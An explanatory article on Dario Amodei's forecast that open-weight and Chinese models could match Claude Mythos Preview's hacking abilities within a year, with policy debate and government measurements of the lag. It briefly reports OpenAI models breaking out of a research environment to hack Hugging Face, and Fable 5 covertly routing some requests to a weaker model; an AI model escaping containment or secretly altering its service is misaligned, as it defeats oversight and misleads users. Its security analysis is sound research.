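# Dario Amodei's forecast that open-source and Chinese developers could match Claude Mythos within six to twelve months

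## The forecast and the model it was about

In April 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, estimated that open-source models and Chinese developers could match Claude Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, its newest model, on 7 April and had decided not to sell it to the public because it considered the model too good at finding weaknesses in software and turning them into attacks. Software companies, banks and governments could therefore read the estimate as roughly how long they had to repair their systems before people Anthropic had not vetted had a comparable tool.

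Amodei gave the estimate to John Thornhill, innovation editor of the Financial Times, for the paper's interview series "Lunch with the FT". Thornhill later discussed the meeting in *AI Labs* (2026), from the paper's technology podcast, FT Tech Tonic. The interview came out in mid-April, no later than the 18th, because by then at least one other site had quoted Amodei's line "There's no end to the rainbow", by which he meant that AI progress was not slowing down.

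The fullest account, which Lapshin and Kotova wrote for the financial news site Oninvest, gives the forecast in indirect speech: Amodei "suspects" that open-source models and Chinese developers "will be able to replicate" what Mythos can do within six to twelve months. The English version is a rough machine translation checked by a human editor. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"* quotes Amodei from the same interview on the "big blob of compute", his name for the idea that more computing power keeps yielding better AI. In the Oninvest text, this appears as the "Big Computing Coma". It would therefore be unwise to rely on exact wording such as "suspects" or "will be able to", though the time range and the two groups are more reliable.

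Other retellings kept less. An AI-generated article of 18 April, gentic.news' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), put a direct quotation in Amodei's mouth, with social media as its only source: "China will have a replicate of Mythos capabilities within 12 months." The open-source models have gone, and so has any sign that this was a guess. The lower end of the range has gone too, which matters more than it may seem. Someone who says "six to twelve months" is wrong if a match turns up after three, and someone who says "within 12 months" is right. (The same article described Mythos as the internal codename of a project that Anthropic had not publicly detailed, eleven days after Anthropic announced it.)

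The quotes from Amodei that come closest to the forecast date from 5 May, when he appeared on stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan. Lichtenberg's (2026) *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question about whether the AI cyber 'freakout' is warranted* reports that Amodei "would guess" the other AI labs were one to three months behind Anthropic, and Chinese models "maybe six to 12 months behind". He sounded surer elsewhere in the same conversation. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* quotes him as saying that six to twelve months was the time available "because the Chinese models will catch up by that time". The shift from "maybe" to "will" therefore came partly from Amodei himself, not only from careless retelling. In both reports, he gave the six-to-twelve-month estimate for Chinese models and did not mention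 open-source ones.

Amodei had given a similar range before. In early 2025, he wrote on his blog that the performance of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was close to that of US models "7-10 months older", as The Decoder reported. In the Financial Times' *China's own Mythos is coming*, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, put the gap between American and Chinese AI in the spring of 2026 at about seven months or slightly more. Six to twelve months looks like the usual estimate of that general gap, applied to Mythos. Amodei may have had a more specific reason to think that Mythos's hacking skills would take about that long to copy, but none of these reports includes one.

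### What Mythos Preview could do, and who could use it

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack built on it. For example, a program for viewing pictures might crash when it opens a file that gives an impossible width. The crash points to a vulnerability. An exploit would be a picture file designed to make the program run the attacker's commands instead of crashing. If the attacker can make the machine run any program, security specialists call this arbitrary code execution, the most severe result an exploit can have. Turning a flaw into an exploit is often harder than finding the flaw, because modern browsers and operating systems have defences against this, and an attacker may have to chain several flaws together to get past them.

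In early April, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, and that all the leading browsers and operating systems had at least one of them, according to S&P Global (2026). Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for as long as 27 years, according to Lapshin and Kotova. Anthropic also said that the model had a much greater ability to identify and exploit flaws, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic in talks to give US government access to its Mythos model*. On 5 May, Amodei said that Anthropic had used Mythos to find almost 300 vulnerabilities in the web browser Firefox. Three months earlier, it had found about 20 with the preceding model, according to Lichtenberg's report of the talk, or about 30, according to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk': JPMorganChase's Jamie Dimon*.

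Either way, the number of flaws found rose at least tenfold, but that count doesn't show how many of them Mythos could turn into attacks. Christina Criddle, who covers AI for the Financial Times in San Francisco, argued on FT Tech Tonic that many models, including earlier ones from Anthropic, could already find flaws, and that the significant advance was in exploiting them. If she is right, matching Mythos Preview at finding flaws would be a fairly modest achievement for a rival.

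By Criddle's account, Anthropic planned to release Mythos to everyone as the next general-purpose Claude, until testing showed the company how capable it was at cybersecurity. Anthropic then restricted it to vetted organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. The Financial Times' *Anthropic rolls out cyber AI model days after source code leak* names Amazon, Apple and Microsoft among them, along with the network equipment maker Cisco and the security company CrowdStrike. The programme is meant to let the owners of widely used software find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to it, according to SoftwareReviews' *Anthropic's "The Briefing"*. Criddle cited a Bloomberg investigation that found a group of people had gained access to Mythos outside the programme.

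Some people suspected that the alarm was marketing. Amodei laughed when Thornhill raised this with him, and Thornhill himself thought it a peculiar way to sell a product. The suspicion still matters to the forecast, because a model that was never very far ahead would be easier to match.

In June 2026 Anthropic released two successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model but are offered on different terms. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5 and sells Fable 5 generally, with safeguards such as trained refusals, filters and monitoring that stop it from helping with misuse. News reports often use "Mythos" for any of these models. When Fortune (2026) reported in June that the US government had stopped Anthropic from offering "Mythos and Fable 5" to people who were not US nationals, "Mythos" meant Mythos 5. Amodei's forecast was about Mythos Preview as it stood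 in April, so a Chinese model that equals Mythos Preview fulfils it even if that model is weaker than Mythos 5 or anything else Anthropic has by then.

### What would count as a match

The "open-source models" in Amodei's forecast are more precisely called open-weight models. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and alter it. Fortune explained that people can use such models on their own computers or on cloud networks, and so avoid any control of access by developers or governments. People can use a closed model, like Claude, only through services its developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests and cut off a customer. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, and a skilled user can retrain a model until it stops refusing requests. In a statement Anthropic published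 in July 2026, Amodei called open-weights models a public good so long as they lack dangerous capabilities.

"Open-source models and Chinese developers" are overlapping groups. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release open-weight models, so one release could fulfill both parts of the forecast. But a Chinese developer can also keep a model closed, and a developer elsewhere can publish weights. A closed Chinese model as good as Mythos Preview would fulfill only the part about Chinese developers. It would also change less for defenders than an open-weight model would, since its developer could still decide whom to serve.

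A Chinese company could also match Mythos's capability but withhold its model, much as Anthropic did. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers whether the Chinese government would license such a model, lock it down or allow its release. If the government locked it down, the forecast could come true without outsiders being able to confirm it.

The word "capabilities" is also ambiguous, because Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and a rival could equal it at mathematics or ordinary programming and still be much worse at hacking. The context favours reading the forecast as being about hacking. In Lapshin and Kotova's account, it comes directly after the vulnerabilities and Project Glasswing, and on 5 May Amodei concluded from the same range that "we have roughly that amount of time to fix all these vulnerabilities". That inference only works if the Chinese models are about to gain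 the ability to find and use those vulnerabilities. However, reports of the May event differ on whether the Chinese models were behind Mythos, as in SoftwareReviews' summary, or behind Anthropic's models, as in PYMNTS's. A general lag is harder to test precisely, and other people's forecasts are no more specific. According to ChinaTalk, Jie Tang, a cofounder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, told Elon Musk in June that China would have a model "on par with Mythos" before the end of the year, but it is similarly unclear which capabilities would have to match.

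Even within cybersecurity, a model can match Mythos at one task and fall short at another. It may find flaws but be unable to exploit them, or write exploits for single programs but fail at an attack on a whole network, where the attacker has to break into one machine and move from there to others until it reaches a goal. The British government has tested models on complete attacks of this kind, and Lichtenberg noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did almost as well as Mythos. The number of bugs a model can find also matters. A model that rediscovers one of Mythos's bugs after a researcher has pointed it to the right file has shown some ability, but that is far short of finding thousands.

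The window runs from mid-October 2026 to mid-April 2027 if counted from the interview, or about ten days earlier, from 7 October to 7 April, if counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview. If the 5 May version is treated as a separate forecast, its window runs from early November to early May. Anthropic must have had the model for some time before announcing it, so a lag counted from when it first had the model would be longer than one counted from April. Constantin (2026), in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, reported that Amodei said in October that the company had held Mythos back for four months. Only about two months passed between the announcement and the general sale of Fable 5, so he was perhaps counting from a date before April. The public dates are still better to use because other people can check them.

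All this leaves room for two readings of the forecast, a strict one and a loose one.

1. On the strict reading, somebody releases an open-weight model between mid-October 2026 and mid-April 2027 that equals Mythos Preview at attack as well as at discovery. It builds working exploits for previously unknown flaws in widely used software about as reliably, it does about as well at attacks on whole networks, and testers other than its developer have confirmed both.
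2. On the loose reading, it is enough that an open-weight model from anywhere, or a Chinese model of any kind, performs about as well as Mythos Preview in the same period, either at finding vulnerabilities or on broad measures of general ability. The developer's own tests count.

On both readings, Amodei will have overestimated the lag if a match comes before October, and underestimated it if none has come by mid-April. He gave no probability for the range, so a near miss in either direction would be weak evidence about his judgement.

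Amodei seems to have meant something between the two readings. He was talking about attacks and the time left to prevent them, so the strict reading is probably closer on the kind of capability. The loose reading is closer on whose model counts, because he named Chinese developers without limiting the forecast to those that publish their weights. By May, his estimate of six to twelve months applied only to Chinese developers.

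## What Amodei said follows for security and competition

Amodei argued from the forecast that keeping one model off the market protects people only temporarily, so software owners should use that time to repair their software. He also argued that no single company or country should control the technology, and that AI models should have to pass safety tests, as cars and aircraft do.

The forecast itself only supports conclusions about how long defenders have to fix flaws. If others can build a comparable model in six to twelve months, Anthropic's refusal to sell Mythos Preview delays attackers by about that long at most. They could then exploit any flaw that such a model can find and nobody has fixed. Amodei's views on who should set safety standards, who should be able to buy advanced chips and what should happen to open-weight models depend on his beliefs about China, governments and AI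 companies. Someone could accept the forecast and reject all of those views. Someone could even use the same forecast to argue that Anthropic should have given Mythos to far more defenders straight away, since a short head start doesn't help defenders who lack access to the model.

### Time to fix software

Amodei linked the forecast to software repairs most clearly on 5 May, in his conversation with Jamie Dimon at "The Briefing: Financial Services", an event that Anthropic livestreamed, according to PYMNTS. He said that Anthropic had identified tens of thousands of vulnerabilities and had kept quiet about many of them because the software's owners had fixed only a small fraction. If Anthropic announced an unfixed flaw, he said, "the bad guys will exploit it". He feared a surge of ransomware against schools, hospitals and banks, as American Banker reported, but expected software to be safer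 afterwards, partly because Mythos can also write more secure code. Asked whether there was enough computing power for governments and companies to scan all their software at once, he said that Mythos used a tiny fraction of Anthropic's computing power and that multiplying its share by three or ten would be no problem.

If he was right about that, the slow part is writing, checking and installing patches. Dimon thought JPMorgan, the largest bank in the United States, could probably deal with the vulnerabilities in its own applications in "a year or so", which is the far end of Amodei's range of six to twelve months. A hospital with a small IT department will presumably take longer.

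The inference from "six to twelve months behind" to "six to twelve months to fix everything" also depends on two assumptions. The first is that other American developers hold back their models too. Amodei guessed that they were only one to three months behind, so if one of them sold an equally capable model to everyone without good safeguards, defenders would have three months at best, however slow the Chinese developers were. The second is that defenders can clear the backlog of flaws. The tenfold jump in flaws found in Firefox suggests that each stronger model may find more flaws in software already fixed with an earlier one. Defenders would then face a new deadline with each stronger model.

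### Who should hold the technology, and who should test it

Some analysts thought Mythos had given Anthropic the capabilities of a state. According to Lapshin and Kotova, Amodei told the Financial Times that it would be dangerous for any company or country to control the technology alone, and that Anthropic was therefore working closely with others. According to American Banker, the others in May were the twelve large companies in Project Glasswing and the federal government, with which Amodei had shared his concerns. This arrangement is better than sole control, but Anthropic chose the companies.

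Events in June showed how much power that left with the company and with one government. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes how Fable 5 at first handed some requests to a weaker model, without telling the user, if they looked like attempts to copy its abilities. Anthropic apologised after AI researchers objected, and made the safeguard visible. A day later, the White House ordered Anthropic not to offer Fable and Mythos to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not easily comply, so it withdrew both models from everyone. That month, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that neither governments nor companies could safely be trusted with AI on their own, and that both needed checks.

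If others match Mythos within a year, Anthropic's monopoly will end by itself, which would address Amodei's worry about sole control. He still does not welcome a Chinese equivalent, because he also cares about who else has such a model. In the June essay, he proposed that democracies share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries.

Amodei argued for testing by comparing AI with cars and aircraft, which everyone values but expects manufacturers to build carefully because a badly made one can kill. In the April interview he suggested that a third party such as the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit backed by the AI industry, could set standards comparable to checking whether a car has brakes, airbags and seat belts. On 5 May he argued against a stricter idea, approval of new models in the style of the US Food and Drug Administration. He said the agency slows medical progress a lot,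 and preferred the approach taken with cars, as Lichtenberg reported.

By June, Amodei wanted considerably stronger oversight. He now compared AI to "cars, airplanes, or drugs" and proposed a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control of the AI system, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, a power that a forum publishing seat belt standards lacks. In August he backed something like FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision, according to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026).

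The comparison with aviation is weakest for the open-source and Chinese models in the forecast. A regulator can ground an aircraft but cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded, and an American agency cannot make a laboratory in Beijing submit to a test. Amodei accepts both points. In a post Anthropic published on 27 July, he wrote that testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree because it too has an interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons. Chinese agreement seems much less likely on hacking, because states use hacking tools themselves. Amodei said in May that Anthropic had caught Chinese state-linked groups trying to attack American technology companies with Claude.

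Testing before release also misses accidents that happen earlier. The programmer antirez argued in a reply to the July post that the first serious AI incident would probably happen inside a leading laboratory while its staff tested a new model. In one example that month, OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei's June plan covers some of this risk with security standards for developers and prompt reporting of incidents, but the power to block a release doesn't prevent a model from escaping beforehand.

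### Open weights, chips and the American lead

According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Amodei wrote the July post after Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and after Anthropic declined to sign an industry letter defending open weights. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight AI, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them.

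Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression. Whether the weights are public makes no difference to that danger, and the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. His lesser fear was that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and for these he thought open-weight models potentially riskier than closed ones. He asked for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

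Amodei's denial holds for open-weight models as a category, but the testing he wants could still keep some of them from being published. If an American company wanted to publish weights as capable as Mythos Preview, testers would have to judge the model by what it can do with its refusals removed, and a regulator with the power to block it would have good reason to do so. Amodei answers that testing should determine how risky open models are, and that research into training methods, some of it Anthropic's, may make them safer.

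Amodei and Anthropic argued for chip controls before Mythos. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei said that if the United States and China were neck and neck, neither would be able to slow down. With a two-year lead, he said, an American developer might spend six months of it making its models safe. He hoped export controls would provide that lead. Later that year, Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap.

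For competition between states, this can fit with a forecast of rapid catch-up. Amodei expected AI to keep improving, so by the time a Chinese model equals Mythos Preview, Anthropic should have something better. A developer that always stays nine months behind never catches up. But an American lead, however large, doesn't protect a hospital with unpatched software once an attacker's model is good enough to break in. Chip controls could therefore preserve that lead indefinitely and still only postpone the spread of any particular hacking ability.

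The size of the lead is more awkward for Amodei, because six months of safety work would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but half of a twelve-month lead and all of a six-month one. He wrote in October that Anthropic had already "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back for four months, from February to June, as Constantin reported.

There is also evidence that the controls aren't doing what he hoped. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from twelve to fourteen, over a period in which Washington kept tightening the controls. Anthropic's reply is that China is still very short of chips. A policy paper it published in May cites an estimate that Huawei's total computing capacity would reach only four per cent of Nvidia's in 2026, according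 to The Decoder. Amodei's July post blames smuggling and distillation for much of the rest. Distillation, he wrote, can bring Chinese developers "to within a few months" of the American frontier but cannot make them equal. (A few months is already shorter than the six to twelve he gave in the spring.)

This may be correct, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a wide gap would count as evidence that the controls work and a narrow one as evidence that they leak. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of being unwilling to consider contradictory evidence. The July post does contain one claim that could be proven wrong. If a Chinese developer overtook the American frontier, neither distillation nor the chip shortage could explain it.

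In September Amodei went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Chinese companies would catch up sooner if only American ones slowed down, so he paired the proposal with measures that he thought would widen the American lead over the next three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms commentator, called this contradictory in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), since Amodei admits that slowing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation but also tries to hold China back. The two aims are compatible because, as in the 2025 interview, a lead lets American companies slow down without being overtaken. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with its own reasons to object, but Xiang's criticism is stronger as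 a point about politics, since a government has little incentive to slow down alongside a rival that says it wants to pull further ahead.

### The objection that the argument suits Anthropic

Anthropic sells closed models and competes with cheap open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Amodei wants Chinese developers to have fewer chips and less access to American models' outputs, and he wants tests that a very capable open-weight model would struggle to pass. The Financial Times noted in the April interview that critics in Silicon Valley thought his principles aligned well with the company's commercial interests. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, which sells the chips, had already accused him of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". Regulatory capture here means getting the government to adopt rules that a company can bear more easily than its rivals.

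David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, made the same charge in August 2026. He wrote that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and would handicap the United States against a China that accepted no such limits. Others doubt the motives behind the warnings. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese AI researcher who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that technology companies gain from making AI look more dangerous than it is, because it raises their valuations and their importance to governments. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

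Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, sided with him, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. This answer works well for start-ups but less well for the developers of the strongest open-weight models, who are the open-weight rivals that matter most to Anthropic and would be above any threshold designed to catch Mythos-class systems.

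He can also point out that caution led Anthropic to delay the release of Mythos and, according to a summary of a June interview on CEO Interviews, to give up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off customers in China. These are his own accounts, and the damage is hard to see from outside, since Kahn reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August.

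The forecast doesn't fit the charge of self-interest well, because a chief executive trying to impress investors would be unlikely to tell them that Chinese and open-source developers could match his best product within a year. He could still have a self-interested motive, since a short estimate makes chip controls and testing look more urgent. But whatever his motives, outsiders can test Chinese models to see whether the forecast was right. They can't check his policy proposals this way, so the conflict of interest deserves more weight there.

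### Lambert's objection about computing power and tools

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert raised a different problem in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He was responding to general alarm about open weights, not to Amodei's forecast, because the Financial Times interview had not yet appeared. He recalled that people had called open models extremely dangerous after GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that both scares had passed. He thought people were now wrongly treating the gap between open and closed models as fixed, and he expected the best open models to fall further behind in overall ability.

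Lambert also argued that, besides the weights, an attacker needs a lot of computing power and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. He guessed that a model like Mythos might have around 8 trillion parameters, against about 1 trillion for the largest open models of the time. Running it would take something like 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day. He stressed that these were rough figures. If they are about right, a public Mythos would give the best attackers better tools, but not everyone with an internet connection could use it for attacks.

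That is fair for teenagers, but Amodei was worried about state-backed hackers and ransomware gangs, who can afford $10,000 a day, particularly if a few days' work gets them into a bank. The price is also likely to fall. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI performance was dropping about fourfold a year, which would bring $10,000 down to $2,500 in twelve months, the long end of his forecast. A developer catching up might also get the same hacking ability from a smaller model. Lambert himself thought open models could stay fairly close to the frontier in coding, where public data is plentiful, and he granted that the danger from hacking was far more tangible than earlier dangers had been.

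In August, Amodei used the same fact about computing power to argue that open weights do little to spread power, because people still need large amounts of computing power to train and run the models. If so, this requirement should also keep out some attackers. He could reply that robbing a bank takes far fewer chips than competing with Anthropic, which is probably true. But he and Lambert would then agree that the cost keeps out some attackers and disagree about how many.

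Amodei and Lambert are closer on timing than the title of Lambert's post suggests. Lambert estimated that open models usually take six to eighteen months to reproduce a closed model's capability, a range that includes all of Amodei's six to twelve months. He later wrote in Interconnects that he did not "expect an open-weights Mythos this year". An open-weight match between January and mid-April 2027 would make both forecasts correct.

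If the gap widens, defenders who planned for six months will just have finished their repairs early. Acting too soon against open models would be harder to undo. Lambert warned that a country that banned them would lose its influence over the technology, probably for good, while others kept building it. He agreed with Amodei that the world should not depend on a single company to secure essential infrastructure, but drew the opposite conclusion. Strong open models just short of Mythos would let outsiders judge the danger for themselves, and organisations might adapt them to harden their own software without waiting for Anthropic to admit them to Project Glasswing.

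## How far open-weight models trail, measured by release dates

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail by counting the months between an open-weight model's release and the release of the first closed model that did at least as well on the same test. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) defines the gap as D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the date on which a closed model first reached the same score. For example, Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and it scored 51 on an index of general ability from the firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier.

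This gap shows the age of the model that GLM-5.2 had caught up with. It doesn't show how far GLM-5.2 was behind the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, which scored 60, or how long Fable 5 will go unmatched. Amodei's forecast was about how long Mythos Preview would go unmatched.

Counting backwards from the open model's release and forwards from the closed model's gives the same gap if both kinds of model improve steadily at the same pace, but not after a sudden jump. Suppose the best closed model scored 50 in February and its successor scored 60 in April. An open model released in July with a score of 50 would be five months behind. With a score of 51, it would be only three months behind, because the April model was the first closed model to reach 51, even though the open model would still trail that model by nine points. Counting backwards therefore understates the gap just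 after a jump like Mythos Preview.

### AISI's tests of hacking ability

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, covers the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI chose them because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. It concluded that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months.

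Part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, working out what a program does without its source code, attacking a website or breaking cryptography. AISI sorts the tasks by who could typically do them: 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

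At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI used these 70 of the 96 tasks to compare the results with those of earlier models. When it ran all 96 with a limit of 50 million tokens per task, the same closed models were the nearest matches.

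The comparison for V4-Pro is approximate. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark placed the model somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Measured from GPT-5's release, V4-Pro's lag would be about eight months instead of five.

AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks from start to finish. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete all 32 steps of the attack. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the attacker first explores the network and breaks into a web application, then steals passwords and moves from machine to machine. Later steps include tampering with the system that builds the company's software, and the last step is copying out the company's data. The later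 steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older, and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability. V4-Pro therefore trailed the frontier by at least seven months on this network, and AISI's headline figure of four to seven months describes only GLM-5.2.

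Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps in an earlier AISI test, according to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. AISI later ran a joint test with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives GLM-5.2's average as step 11. GLM-5.2 therefore averaged half as many steps as Mythos Preview but did less than half the work, because the later steps are harder.

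Clark took the longer lag on whole networks as a sign that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. But AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has fewer networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going. Either failure would matter on the strict reading of Amodei's forecast.

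The simulated networks have no defenders or security software, and the attacker faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. This makes the attack easier for every model, so the results are probably a better measure of the lag than of what any of these models could do to a well-defended company.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a full run of 100 million tokens on a network cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. AISI did not run the open models through the companies that advertise those prices, so real costs may differ. If the prices are right, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts would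 help if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds, but not if there is a step it can never complete. These prices are for running models on someone else's servers, whereas Lambert estimated the cost of the chips needed to run a much larger model.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Refusals hardly affected the results. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, usually one involving reverse engineering, but AISI overcame this by asking again a few times.

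The narrowing since 2025 is less certain than the two ranges suggest. They overlap between six and seven months, and the newer one comes from only two models. AISI also warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, one of the largest it had seen. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro had caught up with models from before that jump. But AISI had also seen rapid progress at the frontier up to February 2026, and open models still narrowed the gap.

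AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the costs and benefits of releasing weights, distinguishes the lag between releases from the time a particular attacker needs to get an adequate substitute by any route. A group that gets into Mythos without permission, as Bloomberg reported one had, doesn't have to wait for an open-weight model. A less skilled gang may need months after an open-weight model's release to make it useful.

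### Shorter and longer estimates

Estimates of the lag in general ability tend to be shorter. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The four-month lag came to 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier estimated four to eight months, using other organisations' data.

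Public benchmarks may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the lag was almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, possibly because developers train their models for tests they can see. Private tests may also overstate the lag, since people who run them on Chinese models sometimes rely on hosting companies that serve the models badly.

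The lag in hacking looks longer than the lag in general ability. Barry put the hacking lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026. In November, Lbath, Suri and colleagues fitted parallel trend lines to the record scores of open and closed models on twelve security benchmarks (*SoK*, 2026). The lines were about eight months apart, with a range of 5.4 to 10 months.

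Lbath and colleagues also measured delays in achievements on real software, which were even longer. Around June 2025, an AI agent first found and confirmed vulnerabilities without human help while being right most of the time. An agent running on an open-weight model did the same 9.9 months later. For agents that were right about as often as a human expert, the delay was 13.7 months, but this rests on so few results that leaving out the earliest source could cut it to five months. Part of the extra delay presumably comes from the time people need to build a harness, run the open model on real software and publish what it found, rather than from the models themselves.

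### CAISI's combined scale

To say that a model is months ahead of schedule, researchers need to put models that took different tests on a single scale and then fit a trend to their scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) does this with item response theory, a method from school and psychological testing. A student who solves questions that most others fail is probably strong, and a question that even strong students fail is probably hard. The method estimates ability and difficulty together from the full table of who solved which questions.

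CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model then solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so it has an even chance when its ability equals the difficulty. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), which means that adding a fixed amount to a model's ability multiplies its odds on every task by the same factor. CAISI sets its units so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten.

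For example, a model that solves half of a set of equally hard tasks has odds of 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves 10 in 11, or about 91%. Another 400 points raises the odds to 100 to 1, or about 99%. For a model that solves one task in ten, 400 points raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 10 to 9, or about 53%. In a caption in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, The Decoder described 400 points as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task, but that probability can't rise tenfold for a model that already solves more than a tenth of the tasks.

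CAISI draws a straight trend line through each country's frontier models, starting with OpenAI's o1, the first of them to support reasoning. A straight line on this scale means the odds grow by the same factor every month, so a difference in points can be converted into months. On the separate scale for hacking, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's results on short tasks.

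A single scale treats hacking as one ability, so a model that finds flaws well but exploits them badly can get the same score as a model with the opposite profile. The choice of tests therefore matters a great deal for a forecast about Mythos Preview, whose main advance may have been in exploits.

### How far ahead of schedule Mythos Preview was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, meaning that the best models would have reached its score in about November if progress had continued at that pace. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so Mythos Preview is clearly ahead of the trend, but the size of its lead is quite uncertain. GPT-5.5 was about three months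 ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

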